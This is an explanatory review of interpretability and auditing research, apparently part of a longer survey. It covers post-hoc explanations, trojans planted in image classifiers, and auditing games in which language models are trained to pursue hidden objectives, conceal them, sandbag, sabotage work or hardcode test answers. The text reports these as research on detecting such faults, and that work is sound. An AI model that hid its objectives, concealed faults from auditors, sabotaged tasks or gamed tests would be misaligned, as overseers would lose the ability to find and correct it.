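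This is a strong argument for tables of meaningful features, such as a defendant's age. It is weaker for photographs, where Rudin accepts that neural networks perform much better, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them. It also doesn't help someone who has to examine a network already in use. The objection about the wrong tenth applies mainly to a judge or doctor who has to act on a single explanation. A researcher who treats the explanation as a hypothesis can test it and discard it if it fails.

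*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. The paper cites a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. This result is the most relevant to diagnosis, which requires predictions of that kind. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI's answers came with heat maps. But heat maps are not surrogates, and overruling an occasional wrong answer is different from discovering a systematic fault in the model.

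The other studies that Hatherley and colleagues review are less encouraging. In one, explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept a model's answers uncritically. In another, people working with a model did worse when they were given explanations. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that post-hoc explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious cue. Their defence is therefore persuasive that explanations can help people use a model, but it offers little support for relying on them to find the model's faults.

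*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can contribute to science if it produces hypotheses that researchers then test. This defence is closer to the needs of diagnosis. Oh also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that general methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves, while tests designed for a specific question can do much better.

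### Surrogates built from concepts

People diagnosing a network usually want to know about things like beards and neckties, so grey regions and single pixels are awkward units to work with. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) is a surrogate that predicts a network's answers from scores for named concepts. Researchers interpret its final weights as how important each concept is to the network.

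Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, propose measuring this importance without a surrogate. To test whether a network uses smiles to recognise men, their method finds 50 images that best match "smiling", using a model that links images with text. It locates the smile in each, hides it, and calculates

importance = score for the original image − score with the concept hidden

If hiding the mouth lowers the score for "male" from 0.8 to 0.6, the mouth's importance for that image is 0.2. The method averages these values over the images and divides the average by their spread, so concepts whose importance varies a lot between images rank lower. It needs only the network's outputs, and it also works on networks that write captions. In a test of ten captioning networks, nine were more likely to use male words when a necktie was visible.

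Tokas and colleagues compared Hide and Seek's rankings with reference rankings for three networks. On CelebA, the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.62, while no PCBM did better than 0.29. On a collection of objects and scenes, they were between 0.26 and 0.34, compared with at most 0.21 for the PCBMs. However, the reference rankings also came from hiding concepts, which favours Hide and Seek.

A further test avoided this problem. Tokas and colleagues added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained a network at each level. The more a network relies on the block, the less important real concepts should be to it. With Hide and Seek, the average importance of real concepts correlated strongly with how little the networks relied on the block, at 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on objects and scenes. Two versions of PCBM had positive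 correlations on faces but negative ones on objects and scenes, and a third had negative correlations on both. At least in this test, the PCBM surrogates did not reliably show whether a network had a shortcut.

The result doesn't show that Hide and Seek would have identified the block, which wasn't on the list of concepts. A user with a single network would see only that the familiar concepts had little importance. The method also can't hide something without a location, such as lighting, and it may hide the wrong thing if the model that searches for a concept detects a similar one instead.

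### When a surrogate is the right tool

A surrogate is most useful when an investigator can query a network but not inspect its internals, and has too many possible causes to test one by one. For example, a regulator might only have access through a web interface to a lender's model that uses 50 facts about each applicant. SHAP values for a few hundred real applicants could narrow the 50 facts to five or six worth testing. Facts such as income are also better units for a surrogate than regions of an image, because the investigator doesn't have to decide where one ends and the next begins.

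When someone already suspects that a network relies on a particular feature, testing this directly takes less computation than a surrogate model and is more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues typically ran a model on thousands of altered inputs to produce one LIME explanation, which took about ten minutes for an image network at the time. Testing whether snow affects the prediction for one photograph takes two runs of the network, one on the original and one on a copy with the snow replaced by grass.

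When a surrogate suggests a cause, it makes sense to repeat the fit with different random samples and differently drawn regions, and to check how well it matches the network near the input. The cause can then be tested on other photographs. In the husky example, the weights imply that putting huskies on snow should raise their scores for "wolf", and putting wolves on grass should lower theirs. If the scores hardly change, the surrogate was wrong about the network, however well it fitted the original photograph.

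## How well the tools find faults planted on purpose

Nobody knows all the faults of an ordinary network, so researchers can't measure what share of them a diagnostic method finds. Instead, they plant a fault, hide it from an investigator, vary the tools and count how often the diagnosis is right. The difference between the results with and without a tool measures what the tool contributes. The studies of radiotherapy networks and watermarks did this on a small scale, and other studies have done it with large image classifiers and language models.

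The difficulty of such a test depends on what the investigator already knows. It's much easier to find out why a network mistakes some photographs for cicadas than to find out whether it has a fault at all.

### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They did this by altering a small part of the training data, about one image in 3,000 for most of the trojans, and continuing to train the network.

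| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | With a smiley face, any photograph becomes a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in the style of another image | In the style of a jaguar, any photograph becomes a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that was really in the scene | With a fork in it, any photograph becomes a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

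Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Some of the trojans worked only together with a particular object. For example, the researchers trained the network to output "orangutan" when a green star appeared on a wallet, and to ignore the star elsewhere.

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans. The conditions were generous because the methods received images that contained the trigger. The researchers measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's true location. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, did so consistently. Five others were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

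Five of the six methods that alter the image beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that use gradients. This fits the later finding that attribution maps often highlight whatever stands out.

An attribution map is also of little use without an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which construct images from scratch. The most successful methods used an image generator to produce patches that, when pasted into photographs, made the network give the chosen wrong answer. One of them then searched for real photographs that caused similar activity in the network. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of its images per trojan and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

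Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, and the best method reached 49%. No method worked on style trojans. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though the advantage was not statistically significant. The task was easier than a real diagnosis, because the methods were given the wrong answer to look for and people had a list of possible triggers. But the participants were members of the public, and a specialist might have got more from the same images.

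These results are now mostly of historical interest. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited others to improve on them and reported the outcome in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One team set a new record on the original trojans by refining one of the 2023 methods. Entrants also tried to name the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans, this time without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Style trojans remained difficult.

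Both entries that found every secret trigger compared the network with one that had no trojans. One of them, TextCAVs, looked for concepts that affected an output in the network with trojans but not in the other. This is an effective way to isolate something planted, but it requires a copy of the network without trojans.

### A hidden objective in a language model

For language models, the usual test is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a hidden fault and others investigate it without knowing what the fault is. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

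This result was encouraging, but four teams are too few to measure what each tool contributed, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gets around these limits by having an AI agent play the same game many times. A single agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings.

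Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning the game. This is some of the best evidence for white-box tools, but it comes from one model with one planted objective. Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents, so the agents' success rates may not carry over to other models. Outside auditors will also often have no access to the training data.

### AuditBench

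Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools across many models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice, but others appear only in certain conversations. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up.

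To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant as having it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used examples of unrevealing answers, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. They made 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training.

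The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could chat with the model under examination in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it named ten possible behaviours, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. There were 16 investigations for each combination of model and configuration, 11,648 in total.

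The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. This tool used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran the target on them and gave the agent the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three prompting methods did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The advantage therefore came largely from generating many different prompts automatically.

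The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Source of the behaviour | Concealment training | White-box tools, on average | Best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Milder | Raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Descriptions | Stricter | Lowered success by 3.5 points | 82.6% |
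| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost no effect (about 34% either way) | A modest gain over chat |
| Demonstrations | Stricter | Lowered success by 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

On the models in the last row, the black-box tools also lost almost all of their advantage, and nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone. The overall figure of 58.0% depends heavily on the models trained on descriptions. The best tool makes a model continue a piece of text, which suits a model that has learned its behaviour from documents.

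The averages also hide large differences between the white-box tools. On the easiest group of models, activation oracles and one kind of steering each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate across all the models from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### When a white-box tool helped

In one case, white-box tools clearly helped. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, had learned this from descriptions and had received the milder concealment training. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 runs and activation oracles to 14, though two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. As in a good diagnosis, the agent used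 them to form a hypothesis, then tested it by asking the model about AI policy until it noticed the bias.

In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. A black-box tool that sampled imagined user messages helped the agent find it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

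The design of the white-box tools may partly explain their failure. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens all read the model's activity on 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose others. Activity on those prompts may show little trace of a behaviour that depends on who the user is. A researcher with full access to the model could have examined its activity during a conversation with a supposed Anthropic employee.

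### Useful evidence without a correct diagnosis

Some tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues examined their output separately, yet did not help the agent reach the right answer. They give three reasons:

- **The agent made too little use of a tool.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler prompting tools, the agent never used it. When it did use such tools, it often chose inputs that were unlikely to reveal anything.
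- **Noisy output distracted the agent.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Summaries of automated test conversations had a similar effect. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone.
- **The agent did not turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.** One model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to specific test cases without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

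All three reasons depend on both the tool and the investigator, so a more capable agent might do better with the same tools. But the noise comes partly from the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered the output of the autoencoder and the oracle in several stages because the raw results were too long and noisy to use.

### False alarms

All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, and an agent could name nine wrong behaviours along with the right one without lowering its score. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure false alarms, which can be common. In the first phase of a blind game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the investigators wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

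A later game had a better result, although its faults were easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to conceal it, and added two versions without this training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three trained to sabotage and below 50% for the other two.

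The agent's overall reports and scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. As in AuditBench, collecting the evidence was easier than drawing the right conclusion from it. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the comparison harder than it might be in practice.

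### How a planted fault differs from a natural one

Researchers often call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. The analogy works only if tools find planted faults about as easily as natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults may be easier to find, because brief training on a narrow subject tends to change a small and readable part of a model's activity. A fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Casper and colleagues had the same concern in 2023, since trojans tend to be unusually strong associations.

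AuditBench is also limited because its main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. That model had quirks of its own, so an agent could find a genuine fault and get no credit for it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting matters. They used small language models with about a billion weights and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

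The versions still differed greatly in how easy they were to diagnose. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that the researchers had trained directly, and 16.3% of the time in "student" models, which had learned the quirk from another model's answers. The most realistic method was to work the quirk into the data for one of the original training stages and repeat that stage. The investigator identified the quirk in these models only 10.8% of the time.

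There is no simple way to correct for this, because the ranking of the training methods from easiest to hardest depended on the quirk, the base model and the tool. Retraining on the same data in a different order usually changed the results very little, so the differences were not just noise. The best results generally came from comparing a model with the original it was made from, as in the image competition.

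### Damage from planting a fault

Planting a fault can also harm a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check that the fault is present, and also that the model has kept its knowledge, can still hold a conversation, and resembles the original in its reasoning and internal activity.

In a re-examination of 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car, the models kept an average of 86% of the original model's score for conversation. They reached only 47% on a measure of natural reasoning, where 100% would mean that a judge could not distinguish their reasoning from the original's. One model had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor would learn little from questioning it, but that would not be evidence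 of how well questioning works on ordinary models.

Wang and colleagues then repaired much of the damage by retraining the models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Similarly, in 19 of the models from the lottery study, the logit lens was more successful on those with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Those models had three different quirks between them, so some of the correlation may reflect the quirks themselves.

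In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights to show one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They audited 163 versions with an AI agent. Among models with the racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation (−0.40).

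Whether white-box tools helped also depended on the bias. All three tools tested helped the agent diagnose the racial bias, but steering made its diagnoses of the age bias worse. Black-box audits were more successful on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest moving a model's weights part of the way back to their original values:

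new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × weight after planting

A q of 0.8 keeps 80% of the change that planting made to each weight, so a weight that went from 1.0 to 1.5 becomes 1.4. In one model with the age bias, a q of 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, but at 0.6 or below it became too rare for the test. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% of the original model's level to 97%. This improvement takes little effort, but a model can resemble the original on all these measures and still have a fault unlike a natural one.

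Narrow training can leave a trace that makes a planted fault too easy to find, and damage to the model can make the fault harder or easier to find. A tool's success rate on planted faults could therefore overestimate or underestimate its success rate on natural ones. Wang and colleagues note that their results are correlations, which don't prove that the damage caused the differences.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

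A more direct approach is to test the tools on behaviour that arose naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that searches a model's responses to real users for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 explained a short program and gave the range of a function's return values as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made mistakes of this kind in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's parameters apparently caused most of these mistakes, because when the system changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the number fell to 1 in 30.

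The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test white-box tools. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders, which describe activity in words. None of these tools improved the predictions. The result held for both main target models, for agents based on models from three companies, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. Karvonen had earlier led the development of activation oracles, so he is unlikely to have been biased against them.

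The researchers' explanation is that a planted fault often shows up as something out of place. In the guessing game described earlier, an oracle could detect the word "tree" although nobody had said it. In the programming example, the parameter names are already in the prompt, so learning that the model has represented them doesn't help much. The agent needs to know that the names caused the error. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated such a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

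One could reply that white-box tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had done this. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In all four cases, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool therefore contributed less than it first appeared to, though four cases are few and a correct guess may be one of several plausible ones.

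These results are a good reason to begin an audit with many varied prompts, and to distrust a white-box tool that has succeeded on only one kind of planted fault. They do not show that access to a model's internals is useless, because Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read activity but not change it. Changing it would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. This restriction ruled out activation patching and steering, which are better suited to establishing causes.

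Every behaviour in their test also had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. White-box tools are most valuable when no such edit is available, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it had detected a test without any sign of this in its output. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for the harder ones, but this evidence is indirect. The causal information may be missing from the network's activity, or the tools may fail to report it. They suggest training the tools on their collection of experiments, which could help show which explanation is right.
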